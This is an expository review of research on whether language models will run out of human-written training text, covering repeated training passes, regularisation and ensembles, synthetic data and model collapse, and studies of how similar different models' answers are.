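### What a count of tokens leaves out

Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that data quality has no accepted measure. They treat one dataset as better than another if a model trained on it performs better at a similar size. This definition is sensible, but it means that nobody can judge the quality of the remaining text without training on it. The count also gives equal weight to all text that passes the filter. Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite research showing that owners are more likely to hold back the more valuable content. If so, a 10% loss of tokens could remove much more than 10% of what a model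 would have learned.

The total is also a poor guide to which languages and skills the text covers. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, while one observatory of online languages puts the English share of the web at about 20%. Villalobos and colleagues note that correcting for this would at most roughly double their total. That is a modest change for a forecast of quantity, but missing half the web could matter a great deal to a developer who needs text in Wolof. The estimate would also barely change if every worked example of some rare professional skill disappeared from the internet. Villalobos and colleagues say that identifying valuable skills and the datasets needed to teach them could reveal critical gaps, but they do not attempt this.

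An estimate of when text will run out doesn't show how capable models will be by then. Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably get past the limit by using data more efficiently and by training on other kinds of data, including text written by models. Genewein and colleagues list the data wall first among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence, and they consider it unclear how far generated data can be used to pretrain the next generation of models.

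## Experiments on training repeatedly on the same text

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again, and the estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens assumes that doing so is as good as having three to five times more text. Text will run out later than Villalobos and colleagues forecast if the true multiplier is larger, and sooner if it is smaller. Researchers have tried to measure the multiplier by making text artificially scarce.

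Their experiments all fix the number of distinct tokens, at 200 million for example, and train many models on only those tokens. They vary the number of passes (complete readings of the text), the size of the model and the strength of regularisation (any method that discourages a model from memorising its training text). They then measure each model's loss on text it has never seen, because loss on the training text is misleading: it keeps falling as the model memorises. A model that has read one recipe fifty times can predict every word of it and still have become worse at predicting a new recipe. Researchers call this overfitting, and they detect it when loss on unseen text stops falling and begins to rise.

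Chai and Xiong (2026) point out in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that the results also depend on the comparison. Comparing ten passes over a dataset with one pass over the same dataset shows whether it is worth training for longer. Comparing them with one pass over ten times as much fresh text shows how much the lack of fresh text hurts performance. Ten passes over a small dataset may work much better than one pass over it, yet much worse than one pass over the larger dataset.

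### The four-pass result

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). In their largest comparison, they trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes through 44 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size on a single pass through 178 billion distinct tokens. Both runs used the same compute, and the model trained on repeated text had a loss only 0.5% higher. Further passes helped less, and the benefit of each additional pass dropped steeply after about 16.

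They summarised the pattern in a formula:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−r/R\*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens, r is the number of extra passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that determines how quickly repetition loses its value. The result is the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful. When r is much smaller than R\*, a repeated token is nearly as useful as a fresh one. As r grows, the result approaches but never exceeds U × (1 + R\*).

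Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R\* at about 15. Four passes include three repeats, so the multiplier is 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7. Training on 15 trillion tokens four times would therefore be as good as training on about 56 trillion fresh tokens. Sixteen passes give a multiplier of 10.5, and the multiplier approaches 16 as the number of passes grows.

This formula allows the gains to level off but not to reverse, although they did reverse in some of the experiments. Models trained for 44 passes, for example, began to get worse partway through. Muennighoff and colleagues expected suitable regularisation to prevent this.

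### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested that expectation in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by asking how low the loss could go on a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They mostly used 200 million tokens of web text. They began with a standard recipe, making more passes over the text and training larger models with the usual amount of regularisation, but this soon stopped lowering the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss the recipe reached was 3.75.

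The first change was to weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero, which makes it harder for a model to memorise a single passage. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, but the best settings in these experiments ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, larger models performed better throughout the range tested. The curve fitted to these results approaches a loss of 3.43 as the model grows without limit.

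The other change was to train an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. The members read the same text but start from different random parameters and see the text in a different order. According to a theory that Kim and colleagues cite, this helps because a single model tends to learn only one of several clues that would each allow a good prediction, while separate models tend to learn different ones. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. The estimated loss fell to 3.17 when both the number of members and their size grew without limit.

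Kim and colleagues expressed these gains as savings in data by calculating how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Recipe, with 200 million distinct tokens | Estimated best loss | Data the standard recipe would need | The same, using only models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

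The standard recipe would need about a billion tokens, or 5.17 times as many, to match what the best recipe could get from 200 million. That estimate relies on two extrapolations, first to infinitely many ensemble members and then to infinitely large ones. The lower figure of 3.75 is safer because it comes from a real ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Tests with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens showed similar gains in data efficiency, and the fitted curves imply that these gains would persist with more text.

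Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues therefore had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the new model 3.36. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model and needed an eighth of the compute to run, although producing it still required training all eight models in the ensemble.

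The gains also appeared on three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, where the best ensemble scored about 9% higher, on average, than the best model from the standard recipe. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematics. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one copy trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion. They describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but part of it came from better settings, since the run on the full dataset used the original ones. About half of the improvement over ordinary training on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and more passes over the data, and half from the ensemble. Strong weight decay did not help in this experiment.

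Other forms of regularisation can add to these savings. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained their models to predict the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden at random. Adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

However, fresh text still helps. The curves that Kim and colleagues fitted for their best recipe imply that, even with unlimited compute, doubling the number of distinct tokens from 200 million to 400 million would lower the loss by nearly 0.2. Better methods get more out of each token, but a developer with more text can use the same methods and train a better model.

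### How quickly repeated text loses its value

Several studies from 2026 replace the single constant of 15 with something that depends on the model. Lovelace and colleagues keep the Chinchilla law, count repeated tokens as fresh, and add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes and to the parameters per distinct token. It therefore grows fastest when a large model is trained on a small amount of text many times, and it can make the total loss rise. Strong weight decay reduced the penalty by about 70%.

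Their law also implies a different way to spend compute. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the best choice under the 2023 formula is a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data, while under the new law it is a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model's loss was about 0.09 lower.

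Qin and colleagues keep the effective-token formula but let R\* vary. In their experiments, R\* fell as models grew and as the amount of distinct text per parameter increased. The table applies their fitted constants to two cases and compares the results with the 2023 estimate. Each entry is the number of fresh tokens that one distinct token is worth after all the passes.

| Passes | R\* = 15, the 2023 estimate | R\* = 4.0, for 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens | R\* = 0.22, for 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
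|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 5.0 | 1.22 |

The middle case illustrates their division of training into compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound stages. After one pass over 12 billion tokens, the 600-million-parameter model has a predicted loss of about 2.71. Training is compute-bound while more passes over the same tokens lower the loss to about 2.36, data-bound while fresh text lowers it to about 2.02, and model-bound after that.

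For the trillion-parameter model, the stage in which training is limited by compute almost disappears. Repeating its text without limit would lower its loss by less than 0.003, while doubling its fresh text would lower it by about 0.008. If this is right, a leading model becomes limited by data soon after its first pass through the text.

But the last column is extrapolated from models with at most 600 million parameters, and it may be too pessimistic. Qin and colleagues' constants imply that the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on the same text should have a loss about 2% higher than the one trained on fresh text, but the measured difference was 0.5%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different text. Chai and Xiong also found the opposite trend, with the value of repeated tokens rising with the number of training tokens per parameter and hardly depending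 on model size. They measured that value directly against models trained on fresh text instead of inferring it from a fitted law. In every case, a second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text.

In their experiments, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the total number of tokens read, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. For a trillion-parameter model with 15 trillion distinct tokens, that is about nine passes. Under the law that Qin and colleagues fitted, repeated tokens would be worth only 7% as much as fresh ones, on average, after four passes. Both laws describe small models reasonably well, but their predictions for this large one differ greatly.

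The effect of repetition also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources. After 16 passes, the model trained on computer code had clearly begun to get worse, while the one trained on books had not. Code is more repetitive than prose, so a model learns less from repeating it. This is a problem for developers, who are already short of high-quality code. Models also did much worse when trained on each portion several times in a row than when trained on the whole collection before repeating any of it.

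### Whether the gains come to an end

Chai and Xiong found that when the amount of text is fixed, loss stops improving at a finite amount of compute. With 500 million distinct tokens, their fitted law predicts the lowest loss for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 operations. Within the range they tested, using more compute for a larger model, more passes or both made the loss worse. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found steady gains from larger models and larger ensembles.

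The training recipe probably explains most of the difference. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and they acknowledge that the minimum depends on the recipe and that loss may keep falling with strong weight decay and ensembles. Loss also reached a minimum with the standard recipe that Kim and colleagues started from, so the two studies agree where their methods are similar.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, provide a more direct test by comparing training recipes on the same 100 million tokens. With weight decay fixed at 0.1 and no ensemble, loss fell to 3.35 at about 10^19 operations and then rose. They then raised weight decay as the number of passes and model size grew, and added ensembles. With these changes, loss was 3.27 at 10^19 operations and below 3.20 at 10^20, and was still falling.

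Regularisation alone, with the better weight decay but no ensembles, delayed the rise in loss in these experiments but did not prevent it. This is less encouraging than the result of Kim and colleagues, whose single models kept improving with size. Kim and colleagues had searched for the best settings at each size, whereas Baron and colleagues predicted the settings for large runs from smaller ones. A developer planning a very expensive run would also have to predict the settings this way, so the less encouraging result may be more realistic.

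Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, offer an explanation of why ensembles prevent the rise. They divide a model's error into a part that all members of the ensemble share and a part that differs from one member to the next:

ensemble error = shared error + (individual error ÷ number of members)

In Yang and colleagues' mathematical model, the individual part keeps growing late in training, which eventually makes a single model worse. Averaging four models cuts this part to a quarter, so the members can learn for longer before its growth outweighs the gains. Small language models behaved broadly the same way. An ensemble of four reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same compute, and its best stopping point came later. These models had no weight decay, so ensembles help even without it. The mathematics describes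 a much simpler learner than a language model, and Yang and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement.

The theory also implies that adding members to an ensemble cannot remove all of its error. Suppose many cooks learned from the same cookbook and each misremembers a bean's soaking time slightly. Averaging their answers cancels the memory errors, but if the cookbook has a misprint, the average will contain it too. The shared error includes whatever the common text got wrong or left out, and in the theory it shrinks only as the amount of data grows. This matters for the inference from convergence because it means models trained on the same limited text will share some errors even with unlimited compute.

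### Distance from the largest training runs

All of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards.

| Study | Largest model in the main experiments | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | 100 million to 178 billion |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion, in ensembles of up to five | 200 million to 1.6 billion |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion | 50 million to 6 billion |
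| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 100 million to 400 million |
| Qin and colleagues | 600 million | 30 million to 30 billion |
| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion, for the largest model |
| Baron and colleagues | 398 million | 25 million to 400 million |
| Yang and colleagues | 680 million | 10 million to 100 million |

These experiments were all far smaller than commercial training runs. DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 165,000 times the 200 million in the main experiments by Kim and colleagues. The largest run by Muennighoff and colleagues used 9.3 × 10^21 operations, and xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, used roughly 50,000 times as many. The evidence for ensembles comes from even smaller runs. Grok 4 used about 5 million times the compute of the largest test by Baron and colleagues. The four-pass result is therefore the best supported of these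 findings.

The experiments are closer to real conditions for languages and subjects with little text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that 100 million tokens is about what remains of one web collection in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering. A developer who wants a model to be good at one of these languages or subjects may be able to get the savings now.

### How much growth repetition could buy

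If datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, a method that makes each token worth m times as much postpones the date when text runs out by ln(m)/ln(2.4) years. Four passes over the same text give an m of 3.7, which postpones the date by about a year and a half, but the forecast already includes this delay.

Strong weight decay and ensembles would add to the gains from repetition, because Kim and colleagues measured their savings against a recipe that already repeated its text. If the savings carried over in full to the largest runs, the 3.75-fold saving would delay the point at which text runs out by another year and a half, and the 5.17-fold saving would delay it by almost two years. The extra regularisation that Xu and colleagues tested would add less than four months. But if the pessimistic extrapolation from Qin and colleagues is right, repetition multiplies the effective supply of text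 by about 1.2 instead of three to five, and the text would run out about a year earlier than forecast.

Ensembles may also be less useful than larger models for some time after the text runs out. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb that training two models is better than putting all the compute into one above about 14,000 × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 trillion distinct tokens, this is about 6 × 10^30 operations, more than 100 times the compute at which Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run to use the whole stock of text. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so it could be badly wrong at this scale.

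Repeating text with better training methods could plausibly add one or two years of growth beyond the forecast, but it may add none. Each developer would gain only once from adopting the better methods. Repetition would also mainly help with a shortage in the amount of text, because a model cannot learn a skill by training again on text that never demonstrates it.

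## Experiments on text written by models

When repeating a text no longer helps, a developer can have a model rewrite it or write something new. Developers call the result synthetic data. DatologyAI (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report heavy use of rewritten web text or gains from it. How long synthetic data can delay the data wall depends on whether it contains anything a model could not have learned from the original text.

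### Where new information could come from

In the most common method, rephrasing, a model called the generator rewrites a document in other words or another format. For example, it might turn "Simmer the lentils for twenty minutes" into a question about how long lentils take to cook, followed by the answer. A faithful rephrasing adds no facts, but it may still help, because a model can learn more from training on a fact in several forms, and because some forms are rare on the web. DatologyAI estimates that less than 3% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use these models through conversation.

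In the second method, the generator receives only a topic and writes something like a textbook chapter from what it has already learned. This can teach the new model facts that its own training text lacked. But the generator learned those facts from human text, so the method mostly moves knowledge from one model to another, along with the generator's mistakes. Practitioners interviewed for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) traced most of their difficulties to the limits of the model that wrote the data. A generator might combine two facts into a conclusion nobody had written down, but someone would still have to check whether it was true.

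The third method, also used in reinforcement learning, is to generate many answers and keep those that pass an outside check, such as running a program or comparing a result with a known solution. The check adds information that the generator did not have. If a model solves a problem once in 16 attempts, identifying the correct attempt supplies four bits of information (log₂ 16), and a model trained on the correct attempts can become more reliable than the one that wrote them. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a variant in which a model writes a large bank of new questions, the system selects those that target the model's current weaknesses, and a separate, trusted labeller supplies the answers. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and is much harder to apply to a history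 essay.

A source document can provide a weaker check. It can show whether the generator made up a rephrased claim, but not whether the claim is true.

### Mixing synthetic and natural text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of the first two methods. It covers more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl. A generator with 7 billion parameters rewrote some of it, either as clear prose in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from keywords found in the web pages. The table compares the results with training on web text alone.

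| Synthetic text | Used alone | One third of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | No faster than web text | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Textbook-like | Notably higher loss | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. The best share of textbook-like text was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. Kang and colleagues suggest that mixtures do well partly because every source lacks some words that appear in the test text, and a second source fills some of the gaps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the web text had the word frequencies closest to those of the test text and still did worse than the mixtures.

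Training five to ten times faster means using a fifth to a tenth as many tokens, but the largest runs would probably save less than that. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text as their baseline, whereas commercial developers filter theirs, so rewriting may have fixed problems that filtering would also have fixed. Larger models also benefited less in their experiments and did worse when the share of synthetic text was high. In the fitted scaling laws, most mixtures have a lower irreducible loss, E, than web text alone, but such estimates are too uncertain to show that synthetic text raises the ultimate limit on performance.

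Larger models did not reliably write better training data. Kang and colleagues had Llama 3 models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rephrase the same documents, then tested the text by training a 1-billion-parameter model on only 5 billion tokens. Text from the 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from the smallest, but the largest did no better, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. DatologyAI also found that the gains levelled off. Training on text from models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave average test scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%. The value of rephrasing seems to come more from the new form of the text than from the rephrasing model's knowledge, which should have given larger models a clear advantage. If so, developers cannot expect rephrased data to keep improving just because their models do.

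### Whether synthetic text can pass the data wall

DatologyAI claims that synthetic text can take a model past the data wall if the text is good enough. The company sells data curation and developed BeyondWeb, the method it recommends, so it has an interest in this result. BeyondWeb rephrases good web documents in many styles and formats. In the main test, DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on 14 sets of questions.

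| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion natural tokens, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion natural tokens, read once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion natural tokens and 10 billion of model-written continuations | 46.2% |
| BeyondWeb, half natural and half synthetic | 50.4% |

BeyondWeb scored 4.2 percentage points higher than the second row, which represents a developer with no shortage of text. Simple rephrasing was enough to achieve most of that gain, without the full BeyondWeb method. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of good web text and a generator's rephrasing of the same text scored 49.2%.

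Some of the gain might come from format, because a model trained on many questions and answers should score higher on tests. DatologyAI's own results suggest that this effect is small. Raising the share of naturally conversational text from about 4% to 50% improved scores by only 0.9 points. Variety seems to matter more in long runs. With 1 trillion tokens, models given a single style of synthetic text stopped improving relative to those trained on ordinary web text, while the BeyondWeb model's lead kept growing.

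The more serious problem is that the generator had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens. DatologyAI acknowledges that the continuations may therefore contain knowledge from outside the test's supply of text, and the same could be true of the rephrased documents. The experiment shows that a small stock of text and a generator trained on much more text can be better than a larger stock, but a developer who has already used the whole web has no generator trained on more text than that.

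### Drawing more from the same text

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents SynPro, a method that aims to keep outside knowledge out of the generated text. SynPro trains a model on a fixed stock of human text and rephrased versions of it until the model stops improving. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator that does the rephrasing, rewarding it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source document, and producing text that should help the model in its current state. The adjusted generator rewrites the same documents and training resumes, in a cycle that needed no more than three rounds.

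Yu and Xiong trained each model on 5% to 15% of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They then estimated how much fresh text, used once, would have produced the same average score on nine multiple-choice tests.

| Parameters | Distinct human tokens | Fresh tokens that repetition was worth | Fresh tokens that SynPro was worth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 3.4 |
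| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

Yu and Xiong summarise the gain as 3.4 to 5.2 times, leaving out the 8.6. If that gain held for the largest training runs and datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, text would run out about 1.4 to 1.9 years later. Strong weight decay and ensembles might give a similar delay, but it is unclear whether the two delays would add together.

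Much of the gain in the 0.8-billion-token experiment depended on rewarding faithfulness to the source. Without that reward, the gain fell from 5.2 to 2.1. The training raised the share of the generator's questions and answers that were faithful to the document from 35% to 96%. The model that judged this had also supplied the reward, but a separate check on names in the text pointed the same way. In another test, Yu and Xiong replaced the outside generator with one built from the 400-million-parameter model itself, and the gain was still 4.8. This is the best evidence in this section that the original text contained more than a model could learn through repetition. However, the test still used some outside knowledge, because the generator also learned from a public set of instructions and from scores given by other models.

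SynPro's text did not fully replace fresh text, even where it led to a higher average score. In all five settings, the model trained on fresh text did better on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, and the model trained on SynPro's text did better on CommonsenseQA, which asks direct questions. The estimated number of "fresh tokens" therefore depends on which tests are averaged. The method also takes more computing, though the generator took only about a fifth of the total computing time for the model with 1.1 billion parameters.

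### Model collapse

The experiments described so far involve one model learning from synthetic text. Problems can accumulate when that model writes the training data for the next one, and so on. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this danger, called model collapse, widely known in 2024. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their work as showing that indiscriminate training on model output made rare events vanish and narrowed the models' behaviour, both irreversibly.

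Rare content can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one recipe in 10,000 is for a particular Wolof stew. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new recipes, and the next model trains only on those. There is a 37% chance that none of them is for the stew, in which case no later model can learn it. After ten generations of this, the chance that the stew has disappeared is about 84%. A dish that makes up 1% of the recipes is almost certain to survive that long. Real models tend to produce rare content less often than people do, which makes its loss more likely.

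This example assumes that each generation discards the human recipes. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) calls that assumption impractical and reviews studies in which developers keep the original data and add synthetic data to it. The stew recipe then remains in the training set, and the error stays within a limit.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Each generation estimates an average from the data, then produces a new batch of data from its estimate, with some random error. If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so ten generations have ten times the squared error of one. If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its random error shifts the estimate a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total is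 then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the first model's squared error, so it never exceeds about 1.64 (π²/6) times that error.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it performs significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the simple case, ten batches of real data would cut the error to a tenth of its original size, while one real batch and nine synthetic ones raise it to about 55% above that original size. Keeping the human data prevents severe degradation, but unchecked synthetic data still contributes nothing. For a developer running out of natural data, this comparison is the more useful test.

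Later work broadly supports the reply. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone and that a high enough proportion of real data keeps training stable. Some theorists are more pessimistic. Kang and colleagues cite a result in which making 1% of the data synthetic caused collapse, and *Context Collapse* puts the figure from the same work at 0.1%. In their own experiments, Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rephrased text, but textbook-like text did show some of the predicted pattern. They tested only one generation, so they could not have seen damage that accumulates.

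Collapse also matters to developers who never intend to use synthetic data, because the web now contains so much of it. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that models wrote up to 40% of the content on popular sites such as Quora. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reduces the harm by making a model ignore, during training, tokens that it predicts with high confidence, since these are more likely to be machine-written. Models trained this way could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse.

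### When developers share similar generators

Synthetic text could make leading models more varied if each developer's generator wrote something different, or it could spread one style and the same facts to all of them. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites studies in which models trained on another model's output inherited its lack of variety and amplified it. DatologyAI found that rephrased text from four families of generator was about equally useful, leading to scores between 48.9% and 49.9%. The choice of generator therefore matters less for performance, but the scores don't show whether the four families wrote similar text.

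Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, offer a mathematical account of developers who train on one another's output. In its simplest form:

diversity of outputs ≤ diversity of real data ÷ (1 + λμ)²

Diversity here is the variance between models, λ is the amount of synthetic data relative to real data, and μ measures how closely connected the developers are. If everyone draws equally on a common pool of synthetic data, μ is 1. If a third of each developer's data comes from this pool, λ is 0.5, and the variance between their models falls to 1/1.5², or 44%, of the variance between their real datasets. With half the data from the pool, it falls to 25%. The formula assumes that models reproduce their training mixture exactly. It also assumes that synthetic text is written from scratch, so it probably overstates the effect of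 rephrasing, which stays close to human documents.

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on four image generators trained on different kinds of pictures. In general, the generators became more alike when they used more of one another's output or had more connections between them.

Vu and colleagues provide more direct evidence for language models, though on a very small scale. They trained three copies of a model with 350 million parameters, each on a different private set of human-written questions, two on science and one on school mathematics. Over 15 further generations, the models trained on mixtures of human text and text that all three had generated. When half the data was model-generated, each model improved on the others' subjects. One model's loss on another's subject fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the loss of the model that had trained on the human-written questions for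 that subject. The three models also came to perform almost equally well on each task, though they may still have given different answers.

Synthetic text therefore made each model's knowledge more varied but the models more alike. The balance could be different in commercial pretraining, which uses far more data and much larger models. Developers may also be able to counteract the loss of variety. *Gap Detection* (2026) ran four generators separately for five generations and steered each toward gaps in the existing text. This increased one measure of variety for three of the four, compared with only accumulating data.

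The three small models in Vu and colleagues' experiment became more alike and more capable at the same time, even though each had started with too little data to do well on the other two subjects. Each improved because generated text carried information from the others' private human examples. People cite the same combination of convergence and improvement as evidence that leading models have enough data, but here it arose in models that had started with too little. In the accompanying mathematical model, developers who exchange information this way can at best match a single developer who holds all of the human data.

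## Measurements of how similar models' answers and errors are

The argument that convergence shows data is plentiful starts from the observation that leading models are alike. Researchers have tested this observation mainly by comparing models' answers to open-ended requests, where many replies would be equally good, and by checking whether models make the same mistakes on questions with one right answer.

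### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known study of open-ended answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, picked 100, and had each of 25 models answer each of those 50 times. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several from Alibaba's Qwen family.

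To compare the answers by meaning, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, and |u| is the length of u when treated as an arrow. A similarity of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If embeddings had only two numbers, a recipe for lentil soup at (4, 3) and one for lentil stew at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The soup recipe and a weather report at (−3, 4) would have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings are much longer lists of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

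When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some shared wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. The result that attracted the most attention came from a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and reported two clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

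In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description. They gave the request 50 times to each of 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them from 43 models in the original project.

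| What the answer compares time to | 15 models tested in the re-examination | 43 models from the original project |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Both sets of answers have one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, and the weaver is not the second most common in either. The description was therefore inaccurate, but the models' answers still varied little, since nine in ten from the original project mention a river. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, because individual models varied their answers less on it than on any of the other 11 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

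Another objection is that Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores they measured with those for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues made a fairer comparison by pairing answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief.

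| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same request, same model | 61% |

The middle row gives a range because the result depends on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm separated the ideas. Jiang and colleagues got the 61% using a setting meant to make answers more varied.

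A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. But answers from the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as answers that express different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this excess is real. The excess is weaker evidence of convergence between companies, however, because the 61% figure describes models repeating themselves.

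### Comparisons with people

"Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors for time. If four in five people would also choose it, the models are reproducing a human habit, but if only one in five would, the models have narrowed the range of answers considerably. Neither group had human answers to compare with the models' answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

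In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took a human baseline from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 open-ended prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, with about three human answers each. They then had 23 models answer every prompt 50 times and measured similarity with the same embedding model as the earlier studies.

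| Source of two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.657 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| One model, asked repeatedly | 0.857 |

Different models' answers were more alike than different people's in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people's answers were more alike. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 had answers more alike than people's, and each of the other eight included a very small model that often wrote nonsense in languages other than English.

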